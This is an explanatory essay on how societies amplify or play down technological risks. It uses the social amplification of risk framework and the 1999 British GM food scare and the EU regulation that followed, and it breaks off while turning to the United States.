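# Public fear of AI and the lessons of GM crops and nanotechnology

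## How societies amplify or play down a risk

Genetically modified (GM) crops met a public backlash that reshaped European law. Nanotechnology, which many observers expected to frighten people next, met almost none. The public response to artificial intelligence (AI) could still resemble either case.

A GM crop is a crop whose genetic material scientists have altered by genetic engineering. A nanomaterial is a material made or used at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, where its properties can change. Upstream engagement, a term that recurs in the history of both, is public discussion of a technology's purposes, ownership and control before products and opinions have settled.

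The social amplification of risk framework is a common tool for comparing such cases. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues introduced it in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why some hazards that technical experts rate as minor cause great public concern and heavy economic losses, while others that experts rate as serious attract little notice. Technical analysis usually defines a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm. By that measure, a hazard certain to kill one person this year is equal to one with a one in a thousand chance of killing a thousand people this year. Most people don't treat the two as equal. They also consider whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it, who benefits and whether the people in charge are competent.

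The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how far the two ways of judging can differ. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation would probably kill nobody. Yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and strengthened opposition to nuclear power. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that it had also made people warier of chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

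### From an event to a public response

The process starts with a risk event, which is an accident, discovery, report or disclosure that sends out signals about a hazard. Most people don't witness the event but hear of it through amplification stations, the people and bodies that receive a signal, alter it and pass it on. Scientists, regulators, newspapers, campaign groups and friends are all stations. The word "amplification" comes from communications theory, where it covers weakening a signal as well as strengthening it. Each station leaves out some of the facts, draws a conclusion from the rest and judges it good or bad, and may attach a symbol such as "big business". Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or deleting symbols might well be the most powerful single way to change a message.

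The amplifying or playing down of a risk can begin in the risk assessment. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. Because the public was worried about contaminated food and groundwater, the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although its staff knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Politicians and reporters therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air.

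Four attributes of the information affect how far a signal grows. The volume of coverage matters whether or not the stories are accurate, because repetition keeps attention on the hazard and reminds people of earlier failures. Dispute among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard and makes official spokespeople less credible. Dramatization makes a hazard easy to picture. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, reports said that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days. Symbolic connotation is what a word brings to mind whether or not the speaker intends it, such as mushroom clouds for nuclear energy or warmth for solar power.

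What people then do with the message depends on four response pathways:

- *Heuristics and values.* Nobody can study every hazard, so people use mental shortcuts, and their priorities settle which hazards seem worth acting on.
- *Social group relationships.* When a party or campaign takes up a risk, positions harden, and members come to read new evidence through the position of their own side.
- *Signal value.* People judge an event by what it seems to reveal about a hazard or its managers, apart from the harm it did.
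- *Stigma.* A place or product acquires a bad image and people keep away from it, as happened with Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State contaminated by buried chemical waste.

Signal value explains why the number of deaths predicts the reaction so poorly. A train crash can kill many people and disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because trains are familiar. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a recombinant-DNA laboratory can cause wide alarm if people conclude that the operators do not understand what they are handling and that worse will follow. Kasperson and colleagues gave five examples of events that may carry a strong signal:

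| Event | What people may take it to mean |
|---|---|
| Scientists report that chlorofluorocarbons are destroying the ozone layer | There is a new risk, and it could be catastrophic |
| Regulators or company officials resign "in conscience" | Those in charge are hiding the danger and do not deserve trust |
| News reports show waste spreading beyond a hazardous-waste site | Those in charge have lost control |
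| Scientists argue over whether a study of disease in a population is valid | The experts do not understand the hazard |
| Regulators announce that a contaminant in the water poses a very low risk compared with other risks | Those in charge do not care who gets hurt, and do not understand how chemicals build up over time |

Of the five events, only the ozone report is mainly news about a hazard; from the other four, people learn something about those who study or manage one. A resignation injures nobody, but outsiders may reasonably assume that an insider knows more than the public. The recent resignations of safety researchers from AI companies are an example. The event in the last row is awkward for regulators because it is an attempt to reassure people.

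The public response has its own effects, which Kasperson and colleagues call secondary impacts. These include lost sales, falling house prices, protests, new rules, higher insurance costs and distrust. They compare the spread of these effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including the French version, then fell by more than 25 percent. Secondary impacts can even change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

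In an invented example of these stages, a chemist at a water regulator finds an industrial solvent in two of forty samples from one town, at a third of the legal limit. The chemist's memo gives the concentration, the limit and the number of samples, and says the source is unknown. The regulator's press office shortens the memo and says the risk is smaller than that of driving to work. The local newspaper leads with a solvent "linked to cancer", leaves out the thirty-eight clean samples, and quotes a professor who thinks the limit is too lax. The organizer of a parents' group then writes to members that the regulator had known about the solvent for three weeks and told families to worry about their driving.

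By this point the message no longer mentions the concentration and is mostly about the regulator. Families buy bottled water, and the next town demands tests of its own. But the parents are still asking where the solvent is coming from, which the chemist's figure never showed. The town might never have heard of the result if the press office had put it in an annex or the newspaper had been busy with an election.

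### Hazards that draw too little concern

Attenuation is the weakening of signals about a hazard, so that it draws less concern or action than expert assessment would suggest. Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon as an example, along with smoking, driving without a seat belt and carcinogenic aflatoxins in peanut butter. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from rock and soil into buildings, and breathing it over many years raises the risk of lung cancer.

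Radon lacks nearly everything that draws public attention to a risk. It has no colour or smell, and it causes no explosions for newspapers to report. Because the gas is natural, there is seldom a company or an official to blame. It collects in homes, where most people feel safe, and decades of living there without visible harm reassure them. Any lung cancer it causes appears late and looks like any other lung cancer. Householders who hear nothing about radon do not test their cellars, so the danger remains.

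Some attenuation is unavoidable, since nobody could get through a day while attending to every hazard. It becomes a problem when people overlook a hazard they could cheaply reduce. Nanotechnology may be another attenuated hazard, though its danger is much less settled than radon's.

Kasperson and colleagues reject the view that experts measure the real risk and the public gets it wrong. They write that there is "no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk". Technical estimates leave out matters that people have good reason to care about, such as fairness and the competence of management. They also leave out the secondary impacts, which are real losses. Public alarm can therefore correct an estimate that was too narrow.

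Their own language is not always consistent with this. In the same paper, they describe biases that cause "distortions and errors", and their opening puzzle treats the expert rating as the point from which public reactions depart. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question the normative view of public trust and risk perception that comes with the framework. It is safest to treat expert assessment as a benchmark that may be wrong, and sometimes it has been badly wrong. Freudenburg and Pastor (1992), in *Public Responses to Technological Risks*, describe a 1975 report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission which concluded that a nuclear plant was less likely than a falling meteorite to kill the average citizen. The commission later withdrew its endorsement of the report's executive summary. When a later analysis compared the report's detailed estimates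 with the record of working reactors, every value from that record fell outside the report's 90 percent confidence bands.

### What the tests found

The first large test compared 128 hazard events, most of them from the preceding ten years. Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992), in *The social amplification of risk*, used these events to argue that the social and economic impacts of an adverse event depend partly on psychological, cultural and institutional processes, as well as on its physical consequences. An earlier report on the same events, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, related each event's social and economic impacts to its physical consequences, media coverage and public perceptions of the risk. Amplification substantially shaped the kind and size of the impacts. It also varied systematically with the characteristics of the risks and events, which counts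 against the idea that publics panic at random. However, this sort of comparison cannot easily separate cause from effect. If heavily covered events also have large impacts, the coverage may have produced the impacts, or editors may have sent reporters to events that already mattered.

Experiments can separate cause from effect, but they involve only a few people in a room, not a whole society. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran an experiment similar to the children's game of telephone. They chose triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was disputed and which almost none of their participants had heard of. In each of 15 chains, the first person read six media articles with different views, for three minutes each, and then discussed triclosan freely with a second person. The second talked to a third, and so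 on for up to ten people. The researchers transcribed every conversation and tracked 61 separate pieces of information.

Most of the facts were lost or distorted as they passed along the chain. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second position and three reached the end, all distorted. The conversations also moved to different subjects, with one chain focusing on breastfeeding and another on Greenpeace protests. Negative statements lasted longer than positive ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, about 24 percent of negative statements remained by the tenth position, compared with about 11 percent of positive ones.

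Participants also bent the message towards their own view. Those who saw more danger in triclosan tended to drop the reassuring statements and add alarming ones, and those who saw less tended to do the reverse, though the correlation was modest (0.25). The slant of a message in turn moved the listener. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this step with a simple equation:

new opinion = old opinion + *s* × (slant of message − old opinion)

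Opinion and slant both run from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1, and *s* measures how readily a message changes people's opinions. In the data, *s* is about 0.45. A listener who starts at 0.5 and hears a message with a slant of 0.8 moves to about 0.64, then passes on a message that leans the same way.

In computer simulations built on this rule, groups of like-minded people changed even a neutral message to fit what they already thought. Worried groups made it alarming, and relaxed groups made it soothing. The same mechanism can therefore amplify a risk or play it down, depending heavily on the opinions people start with. The laboratory participants were already fairly worried about chemicals, averaging 0.65 on the scale, so the simulations would predict a drift towards bad news. The experiment therefore cannot show that people favour bad news about every subject.

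In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether the kind of hazard affects what people pass on. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains. In seven chains, people passed on written messages about nuclear energy, a "dread" risk that people see as uncontrollable and catastrophic. In the other seven, the messages were about food additives. The first person in every chain read articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Across the experiment, 74 percent of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 percent of those about food additives.

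Jagiello and Hills found that messages became more negative as they passed from person to person, and that nuclear messages were more negative overall. They also conclude that dread makes negativity grow faster, but their statistics don't support this, because the rate of change did not differ significantly between the two topics.

At the sixth position, each chain split into two branches, where one person read the previous message along with the original balanced articles and another read only the previous message. Reading the articles cut the rate of distorted statements from 61 percent to 20 percent, but it did not restore the original tone. In the nuclear chains, the sixth message stayed more negative than the first, and the two branches did not differ significantly. With only seven chains per topic, the study could have missed a modest calming effect. Even so, the result suggests that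 an agency may not calm people after a frightening story by reissuing the facts. People who already knew more about the subject changed their opinions less.

Not all experiments point towards alarm. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reused the triclosan articles and found that stress made people amplify the risk less, although one might expect the opposite. In the game described in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players could tell their neighbours that they were safe or that disaster was coming. They sent the safe signal more often, even when a disaster was due and an informant could warn them of it, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings.

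### Objections to the framework

The most common criticism of the framework is that it can explain any controversy after it happens but cannot predict one. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) reports the charge that the framework cannot be tested, along with the reply that it need not predict to be useful, because it organizes evidence about perceptions, values and behaviour and helps in planning public engagement. The 1988 paper had itself called the framework "fledgling" and left open whether a full theory would ever predict particular controversies. *The impact of social amplification of risk on risk communication* (2001), a report for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, tried to go further by deriving testable hypotheses about what triggers amplification.

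The reply is fair, and the chain experiments do show that parts of the framework are testable. But the framework lists so many stations, attributes and pathways that anyone looking back at a controversy will find several of them at work. A factor explains the difference between GM crops and nanotechnology only if it was strong in one case and weak or absent in the other. "Unfamiliar, invisible and in the hands of large companies" does not explain the difference, because it describes both.

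Another objection is that the framework cannot fully explain how the many different media and their users affect one another. Judith Petts, Tom Horlick-Jones and Graham Murdock reached this conclusion in HSE's *Social amplification of risk* (2001), though they judged the framework useful for raising questions. They analysed British newspaper and television reporting of risk during the first half of 1999 and studied how ordinary people made sense of it. They found that people actively combined the news with personal experience and local knowledge, while journalists tried to reflect concerns that their audiences already had.

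The 1988 paper describes signals travelling from source to receiver, which makes it easy to overlook the audience's influence on newsrooms, although the paper counts friends, colleagues and every recipient as stations. Later work addresses this influence through resonance, meaning how closely coverage matches concerns the public already has. Social media further complicate the model. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European food safety report, cites Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that a message can spread more widely online without a matching increase in amplification.

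William Freudenburg's work raises the harder question of whether institutions earn the distrust they meet. Freudenburg and Pastor criticized risk research in general, much of which examined why the public rejected a technology but seldom why industry kept developing technologies that the public rejected. They use the word "recreancy" for an institution's failure to do its specialized job with the vigour that society needs. They also describe a loop. When the public defers to a regulator, industry pressure and tight budgets have more effect, and enforcement slackens. Accidents become more likely, and after an accident criticism grows. The regulator can then tighten its rules, or it can defend itself by calling the critics emotional and ill-informed. A claim that the public is irrational may therefore be part of an institution's defence, and researchers should test it like any other claim.

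Freudenburg and Pastor had evidence that such claims often fail. They cite a review of toxic contamination that included 19 cases where residents were the first to raise the problem with officials. In 18 of these, the residents themselves judged the official response inadequate. Freudenburg and Pastor add that some public fears are unreasonable.

The framework can accommodate much of this. It counts regulators among the stations, and four of its five high-signal events relate to the honesty, competence or concern of experts and managers. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) gives distrust of institutions an important role in amplification. But an analyst can fill in the whole diagram for a controversy, marking distrust as an amplifier, without asking whether the distrust was deserved. Answering that question for GM crops, nanotechnology and AI requires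 separate evidence about how companies and regulators behaved.

### What would count as amplification

The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* notes that people have asked from the outset what is supposed to be amplified. The candidates are media coverage, public opinion, behaviour and policy, and each needs to be measured separately.

News coverage is easy to count, but a count means little without a baseline. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) built one in *Media amplification under the floodlight* from 271,854 American news articles about risk published between 2000 and 2021. They removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends, then looked for clusters of days with abnormally heavy coverage. Only 14 events qualified, accounting for about 3 percent of the articles. COVID-19 also crowded out news of other risks, so coverage of a hazard can fall for reasons unrelated to the hazard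 itself.

Measuring a change in opinion requires asking people the same survey question before and after an event, as Lynn Frewer and colleagues did when they tested the framework on GM food. Behaviour means what people buy, boycott, use or protest against, and it may differ from what they tell pollsters. Policy covers laws, company rules and moratoriums, which are temporary halts to approvals, development or construction, whether formal or in practice. Heavy coverage may not change opinion, widespread worry may not lead to a law, and a government may act on advice that hardly anyone outside it has noticed.

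Attenuation is harder to establish than amplification because it requires a judgment of how much concern the hazard deserves. For radon, experts have made that judgment. Experts disagree widely about AI, so they may also disagree about whether a public that shows little concern is complacent or sensible.

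## The British GM food scare of February 1999

British shoppers had been buying GM food for several years before it became a national controversy. Cheese made with an enzyme from genetically modified yeast went on sale in the early 1990s, and two supermarket chains introduced a paste made from GM tomatoes in 1995 and 1996. Some campaign groups objected, but shoppers accepted both products fairly readily, according to *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British parliament. The tomato paste seemed to outsell ordinary brands, largely because it was cheaper, according to Prospect's *Against anti-science*.

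Two events in 1996 unsettled this. In March the health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, most likely caused by beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". *Public perception of a range of potential food risks* (Kirk, Greenwood and colleagues, 2002) cites figures showing that beef consumption dropped by 40 percent in the week after media interest began. The announcement also set off a long argument about how the government had handled BSE over the previous decade.

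In the autumn, shipments of North American soya and maize began to arrive with GM and conventional crops mixed together. Shoppers could refuse GM tomato paste because it was labelled, but they could not avoid unlabelled GM ingredients in processed food. Durant and Lindsey think this changed the whole debate. The mixed shipments also brought together environmental groups, consumer organizations and organic farmers, who spent the next two years lobbying against GM food. In July 1998 English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, called for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting.

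### Pusztai's potatoes

Arpad Pusztai had worked for 37 years at the Rowett Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Aberdeen. In August 1998 he said on the television programme *World in Action* that rats fed on GM potatoes had stunted growth and a defective immune system. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a type of protein that may help protect crops. No other scientists had reviewed the results, and the institute suspended him within days. The suspension had a high signal value because viewers who could not judge the rat data could still draw conclusions from the suspension of a scientist who had warned the public.

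The government continued to support the technology. In January 1999 one official committee reported no evidence that GM crops endangered British wildlife, and a House of Lords committee said that the benefits of GM food greatly outweighed the risks. But in early February the leader of the Opposition, William Hague, broke with a long-standing cross-party consensus and demanded a moratorium. The prime minister, Tony Blair, refused. The *Daily Mail* launched a campaign against GM food on 6 February, and the *Independent on Sunday* launched another the next day.

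On 12 February the *Guardian* published a letter from about twenty scientists supporting Pusztai. An environmental organization had arranged the letter. GM food then led the national news for more than a week. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside Blair's official residence. Newspapers pursued the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, whose family owned a supermarket chain, over possible conflicts of interest. The *Guardian* wrongly linked him to the patent on a gene that Pusztai suspected of harming the rats, and its editor apologized the next day. The patent belonged to Monsanto, an American biotechnology company.

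### What became of the rat study

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asked six anonymous reviewers to examine the data. Its *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) concluded that the work was flawed in design, execution and analysis, and that nobody should draw conclusions from it.

The most serious problem was the rats' diet. The GM potatoes contained almost 20 percent less protein than the unmodified ones, so in the long, 110-day trial the researchers gave the rats on GM potatoes extra protein to prevent starvation. Any difference between the groups could have come from poor diet rather than the genetic modification. The researchers also seem to have known which rats had eaten which potatoes when they took the measurements, which could have unconsciously biased them. They tested several diets on small groups of animals, so they made many comparisons,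 some of which would look significant by chance.

Pusztai (1999) answered the last point in *Memorandum submitted by Dr Arpad Pusztai*, his evidence to a parliamentary committee. He conceded that the effects were small but argued that there were more significant differences in organ weight than chance would produce. This does not address the problem of diet. An underfed rat is likely to have several abnormal organs at once, as the Royal Society pointed out, so underfeeding alone may explain many of the differences.

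The medical journal *The Lancet* published part of the work in October 1999. Pusztai and Stanley Ewen, a pathologist at Aberdeen University, now argued that the process of genetic modification had affected cells in the rats' stomachs and intestines. Times Higher Education reported that two of the journal's own reviewers criticised its decision to publish. The BBC (1999) reported that the journal's editor, Richard Horton, told critics that the public had grown suspicious of scientists' reassurances after BSE and wanted a more open debate. Horton also said that publication did not vindicate Pusztai's earlier claims. The Royal Society's president, Aaron Klug, objected that the experiment used too few animals and had no control group on a low-protein diet, according to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*. Such a group could have shown whether the shortage of protein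 alone could explain the results.

So the study gave no good evidence that GM food was dangerous or that it was safe, and the Royal Society wrote that it could not categorically rule out harm. Even a perfect experiment on one potato with one inserted gene could not have shown whether GM food in general was safe.

### What the newspapers printed

Durant and Lindsey counted 1,854 articles on biotechnology or genetics in eleven national newspapers between 8 January and 8 June 1999, excluding routine reports of forensic DNA tests. Of these, 1,150 were about GM food itself, roughly 53 a week, and another 372 mentioned it in passing. The weekly count peaked on 14–20 February. It had smaller peaks in mid-March, when the big supermarkets abandoned GM ingredients, and in mid-May, when the Royal Society and the British Medical Association published reports.

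They divided the period into phases and recorded what kind of journalist had written each news article, where they could tell:

| Phase | Dates in 1999 | News by political journalists | News by science and technology journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude | To 31 January | 41% | 5% |
| Gathering storm | 1–10 February | 40% | 0% |
| Storm breaks | 11–12 February | 45% | 0% |
| Storm | 13–20 February | 38% | 10% |
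| Heavy rain | 21 February – 8 June | 32% | 13% |

Science journalists wrote none of the news in the days when the story took off. They wrote more of the background features than any other group, but by then editors were treating GM food as a political story. Political reporters would naturally ask whether a minister had a conflict of interest before asking how much protein the rats had eaten. This probably explains much of the discomfort among the many scientists who thought the coverage unscientific.

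Articles on GM food mentioned BSE most often before the peak. BSE appeared in 25 percent of articles in the prelude, 15 percent in the first ten days of February and 13 percent over the whole period. Durant and Lindsey take this as strong confirmation that the BSE crisis helped to bring on the controversy. The timing is consistent with this, but the figures measure how often journalists mentioned BSE, not how many readers had it in mind, and three-quarters of the early articles did not mention it.

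Durant and Lindsey found that coverage depended more on whether a newspaper was campaigning than on whether it was a tabloid, although politicians and scientists tended to blame the tabloids. On 16 February the *Mirror*, a tabloid campaigning for labelling, called Blair "The Prime Monster" for eating "Frankenstein food", while the *Daily Telegraph*, a broadsheet without a campaign, reported that he had given GM foods "his blessing". The same difference appeared between two broadsheets. The *Guardian* headline "Gene crops could spell extinction for birds" ran within a day of the *Times* headline "Wildlife risk to be investigated". Before February, about a third of the campaigning newspapers' articles were commentary, while the other newspapers printed no commentary.

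Durant and Lindsey compared the two divisions by testing how much the mix of news, features and commentary differed. Their chi-squared statistic, which is higher when a difference is harder to attribute to chance, was 66.9 for campaigning against non-campaigning papers and 34.4 for broadsheets against tabloids. If both tests used all 1,854 articles, these values correspond to about 0.19 and 0.14 on a scale where 0 means an identical mix and 1 means no overlap. Campaigning made more difference, but neither gap was large. The classification was also partly circular, because they identified the unofficial campaigners by their emotive headlines and language, among other things.

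### Resonance and policy sensitivity

A newspaper cannot always start a national controversy. Durant and Lindsey recall that the *Sunday Times* once campaigned alone against the accepted science of AIDS and failed. To explain why some press campaigns succeed and others don't, they use a model in which the media stand between the public, policymakers and interest groups such as scientists, companies and campaigners. The model has two links that can be strong or weak.

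Resonance is the match between media coverage and the public's existing concerns. The stronger it is, the more readers respond, the more editors print, and the more the worry grows. Durant and Lindsey call this "feed-forward" and decline to say that either the media or the public drove the other. In early 1999 the *Daily Mail* and the *Express* were competing for circulation, and each tried to outdo the other as the champion of readers who disliked GM food.

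Policy sensitivity is the degree to which policymakers respond to media coverage and public opinion. Even heavy coverage can leave policy unchanged if ministers feel able to ignore it. The Labour government of 1999 was anxious to restore confidence in food safety after BSE, and Durant and Lindsey think it could hardly have been more attentive. Even so, Blair kept refusing a moratorium. The government instead reviewed its advisory committee on GM crops and announced two new genetics commissions. The European moratorium and the British public debate of 2003 came later.

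Like the wider framework, the model can explain any media storm after the event. Testing it requires evidence of what people thought beforehand.

### The fear passed but the benefits did not recover

Lynn Frewer and colleagues had such evidence, because they had asked people about GM food before the coverage increased and asked again during and after it. Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The media and genetically modified foods*, report that perceived risk rose with the coverage and fell back as it faded. Trust in the institutions that regulate food did not change. Perceived benefit dropped and did not recover, remaining low for at least a year after the first reports, according to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*

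The rise and fall in perceived risk fits the social amplification framework, but the coverage may not have been the only cause. Supermarkets were removing GM ingredients during the same months, and people may have worried less because they thought they were no longer eating them.

Other surveys give a mixed picture. Kirk and colleagues questioned 1,182 people in late 1998 and followed up those who were willing during 1999. They found no dramatic change in how much people dreaded GM food. However, only a third of those approached took part in the first round, and the researchers pooled answers from February, April and July 1999, which would hide a short spike in fear. The market research firm Mintel found that the share of adults who named GM food as their greatest food worry rose from 36 percent in 1998 to 47 percent in 1999, according to Just Food. That question ranks worries against each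 other, so the figure could rise even if nobody became more afraid of GM food.

The lasting loss of perceived benefit may have mattered more than the fear. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, used a 1999 survey to sort 4,524 Europeans by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations. They then looked at how many in each group wanted to encourage it:

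| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Share who would encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| No benefit and no risk | 6% | 27% |
| No benefit and risk | 62% | 17% |

Convincing someone in the bottom row that GM food is useful, even if they still think it risky, moves them to a group where 52 percent are supporters, whereas convincing them only that it is safe moves them up one row, where 27 percent are. Most official communication at the time tried to convince people that GM food was safe. Gaskell and colleagues compare GM food with mobile phones, which people kept buying because they found them useful, despite frequent reports that the phones might harm the brain.

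The table records opinions at one point in time, though, so it cannot show that changing someone's mind about benefits would change their support. People may deny that GM food has benefits because they already dislike it. Gaskell and colleagues are cautious about how people reach these judgements. But the pattern held when they allowed for trust, scientific knowledge, education, gender and general optimism about technology, and it fits the earlier sales. The tomato paste was cheaper. The imported soya might save growers money on pesticides, but shoppers saw no difference in price or taste. A shopper who sees nothing to gain can refuse a product over a very small doubt, without being frightened of it.

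### The shops withdraw

The frozen-food retailer Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-label products in April 1998, four months before Pusztai appeared on television and ten months before the peak of coverage. On 10 February 1999 the *Daily Mail* reported that Sainsbury's would label hundreds of products with GM-derived ingredients, and claimed credit for the decision. By the week of 14–20 March, about a month after the scientists' letter, the major supermarket chains were in what Durant and Lindsey call "a mass retreat". Food manufacturers were also withdrawing, and most of the industry soon stopped using GM ingredients.

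These were secondary impacts, and they came faster than any change in the law. Food companies had a reason to drop GM soya even if they did not believe it was dangerous. Few customers would have missed it, while many might have gone to a competitor to avoid it, so once some chains had withdrawn it, the others had little reason to keep it. The withdrawal also outlasted the fear, because supermarkets had no reason to restock an ingredient that nobody asked for, even when people worried less. The scare also affected farming, as protesters threatened to wreck experimental plots, commercial planting became a more distant prospect, and organic farming grew more popular.

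### A press panic or reasonable distrust?

Many politicians and scientists thought the newspapers had created the alarm. Blair complained of "two weeks of misinformation". Nigel Hawkes, science editor of the *Times*, called the affair a "media feeding frenzy" and pointed out that the *Guardian* had left out two important facts: nobody intended the potatoes as human food, and the inserted gene was for a toxin. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Campaigning papers were commenting on GM food before the story broke, some of what they printed was false, and perceived risk rose and fell with the coverage.

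But Hawkes also notes that the *Mail on Sunday* had run an almost identical article at the end of January, and it passed unnoticed. In the two weeks between the articles, the Opposition had taken up the issue and two newspapers had launched campaigns, so the facts about the rats cannot explain the reaction by themselves. Iceland's decision and English Nature's call for a moratorium predated both articles. The press undoubtedly increased the alarm, but concern about GM food already existed.

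The sociologist Brian Wynne argued instead that people were responding to how institutions handled uncertainty, not simply misjudging a risk. In focus groups that Wynne and colleagues ran in several European countries, participants took it for granted that nobody could foresee every consequence of a new technology. They did not demand zero risk, but they reacted badly when officials denied any uncertainty. This was a reasonable attitude after BSE. On the morning of 12 February, when the BBC's science correspondent began to explain that scientists knew far more about GM food than they had about BSE, the presenter John Humphrys replied, "Well, they told us that about BSE".

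An opinion poll in early February, before the scientists' letter, found that most people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions about food safety, so the distrust predated the peak. This may be why Frewer and colleagues saw no fall in trust during the coverage, although their result would look the same if alarming headlines had raised people's fears without affecting their view of regulators. People who distrusted the government because of BSE had good reason to, and they were entitled to ask for better testing and clear labels, but their distrust did not make Pusztai's results any stronger.

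Distrust after BSE cannot be the whole explanation either, because shoppers seem to have kept buying GM tomato paste after Dorrell's announcement in 1996. The paste was labelled and cheaper, but the soya that followed was neither, and it gave campaigners and newspapers a grievance that most households shared.

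## From GM scare to law in Europe, and why the United States differed

British supermarkets could choose to drop GM ingredients in 1999, but the British government could not decide alone which GM crops to allow. Since 1990, the European Union's member states had jointly decided which ones could be sold. A company applied to one government. If that government was in favour, the others could object, and an objection sent the application to a vote in which larger countries had more votes.

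### How five governments stopped approvals

The 15 member states had 87 votes between them, and an approval needed 62, so any group with 26 votes could deny it the required majority. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had 30 votes, declared that they would seek to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Campaigners therefore needed to win over only a few governments.

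When ministers failed to agree on an application, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could still approve the crop itself. It did so in January 1997 for an insect-resistant maize that France had supported almost alone. Austria and Luxembourg responded by banning the maize under a safeguard clause, and France later joined the blocking group. After that experience, the Commission let applications wait. The EU approved no new GM crop or food between October 1998 and May 2004, although it never legally declared a moratorium.

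Jaspers (2012), in *Not Another GMO*, lists scientific uncertainty among the most widely cited reasons for the halt. Critics asked whether the crops might pass their genes to other organisms or have uncontrollable effects. Ethical objections and the run of food scares added to the pressure, as did the argument that the benefits did not justify the risks. A handful of multinationals, led by Monsanto, dominated the industry, and the image of an American company forcing its seeds on European farmers was very useful to campaigners.

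### The new rules on labels and tracing

The EU rewrote its law in two stages. Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 rules on releasing GM organisms into the environment. Companies now had to assess indirect and delayed effects as well as immediate ones, and to monitor a crop after it went on sale. Approvals lasted at most ten years. The directive defines a GM organism as one whose genetic material has been changed in a way that "does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". That wording later determined how the EU treated gene editing.

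Two regulations followed in 2003. One created a single procedure for GM food and animal feed, with a scientific assessment by the new European Food Safety Authority. The other required each business in the supply chain to tell the next that a product was GM or came from a GM crop. Labels became compulsory even for refined products such as soya oil, in which a laboratory may find no trace of the altered gene. Inspectors must then rely on the paperwork, so the EU needed tracing as well as labels. Food needs no label if its GM traces are accidental and make up no more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient.

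Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no label. This exemption mattered because European livestock farmers depended on imported soya, much of it GM, and could not easily replace it. Retailers could promise shoppers food without GM ingredients while the farms that supplied them kept buying GM feed.

Retailers' choices and the law reinforced each other. In March 1999 Sainsbury's joined chains in other countries, including Carrefour in France and Migros in Switzerland, to find non-GM supplies. By the time the labelling rules applied in 2004, food manufacturers had already changed their recipes. Few changed them back, which would have meant printing "genetically modified" on the packet. Shoppers therefore rarely saw or tried a labelled GM product, and no large group of customers had a reason to defend GM food. Even a company that won approval for a crop had almost nobody to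 sell the food to.

### The trade ruling and the national opt-outs

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, which had caused "undue delay" in handling applications. It also found delays in 24 of the 27 product applications it examined. National bans in six member states also broke WTO rules, because the governments had not based them on a proper risk assessment.

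The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. Because approvals had resumed in 2004, the EU could accept most of the ruling without changing its laws. Several national bans stayed in place.

After 2004, EU governments still repeatedly failed to reach a qualified majority for or against a crop, and the Commission approved dozens for import as food or feed. But in 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. By that October, 17 countries had asked for exclusions covering all or nearly all of their territory, along with Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. EU farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize first approved in 1998 and grown mainly in Spain and Portugal.

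With the opt-outs, governments no longer had to present every objection as a dispute about science. They could say openly that they disliked patents on seed or wanted to protect their organic farmers. But many governments that banned planting continued to allow imports of GM feed, which would have been harder for them to give up.

### Monarch caterpillars and StarLink maize

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 to treat food from GM plants much like other food and to require a special label only if its composition had changed in an important way. Companies needed clearances from existing agencies for some crops, but Congress passed no separate GM law. By the time the British scare began, American farmers were already planting GM soya and maize on a large scale.

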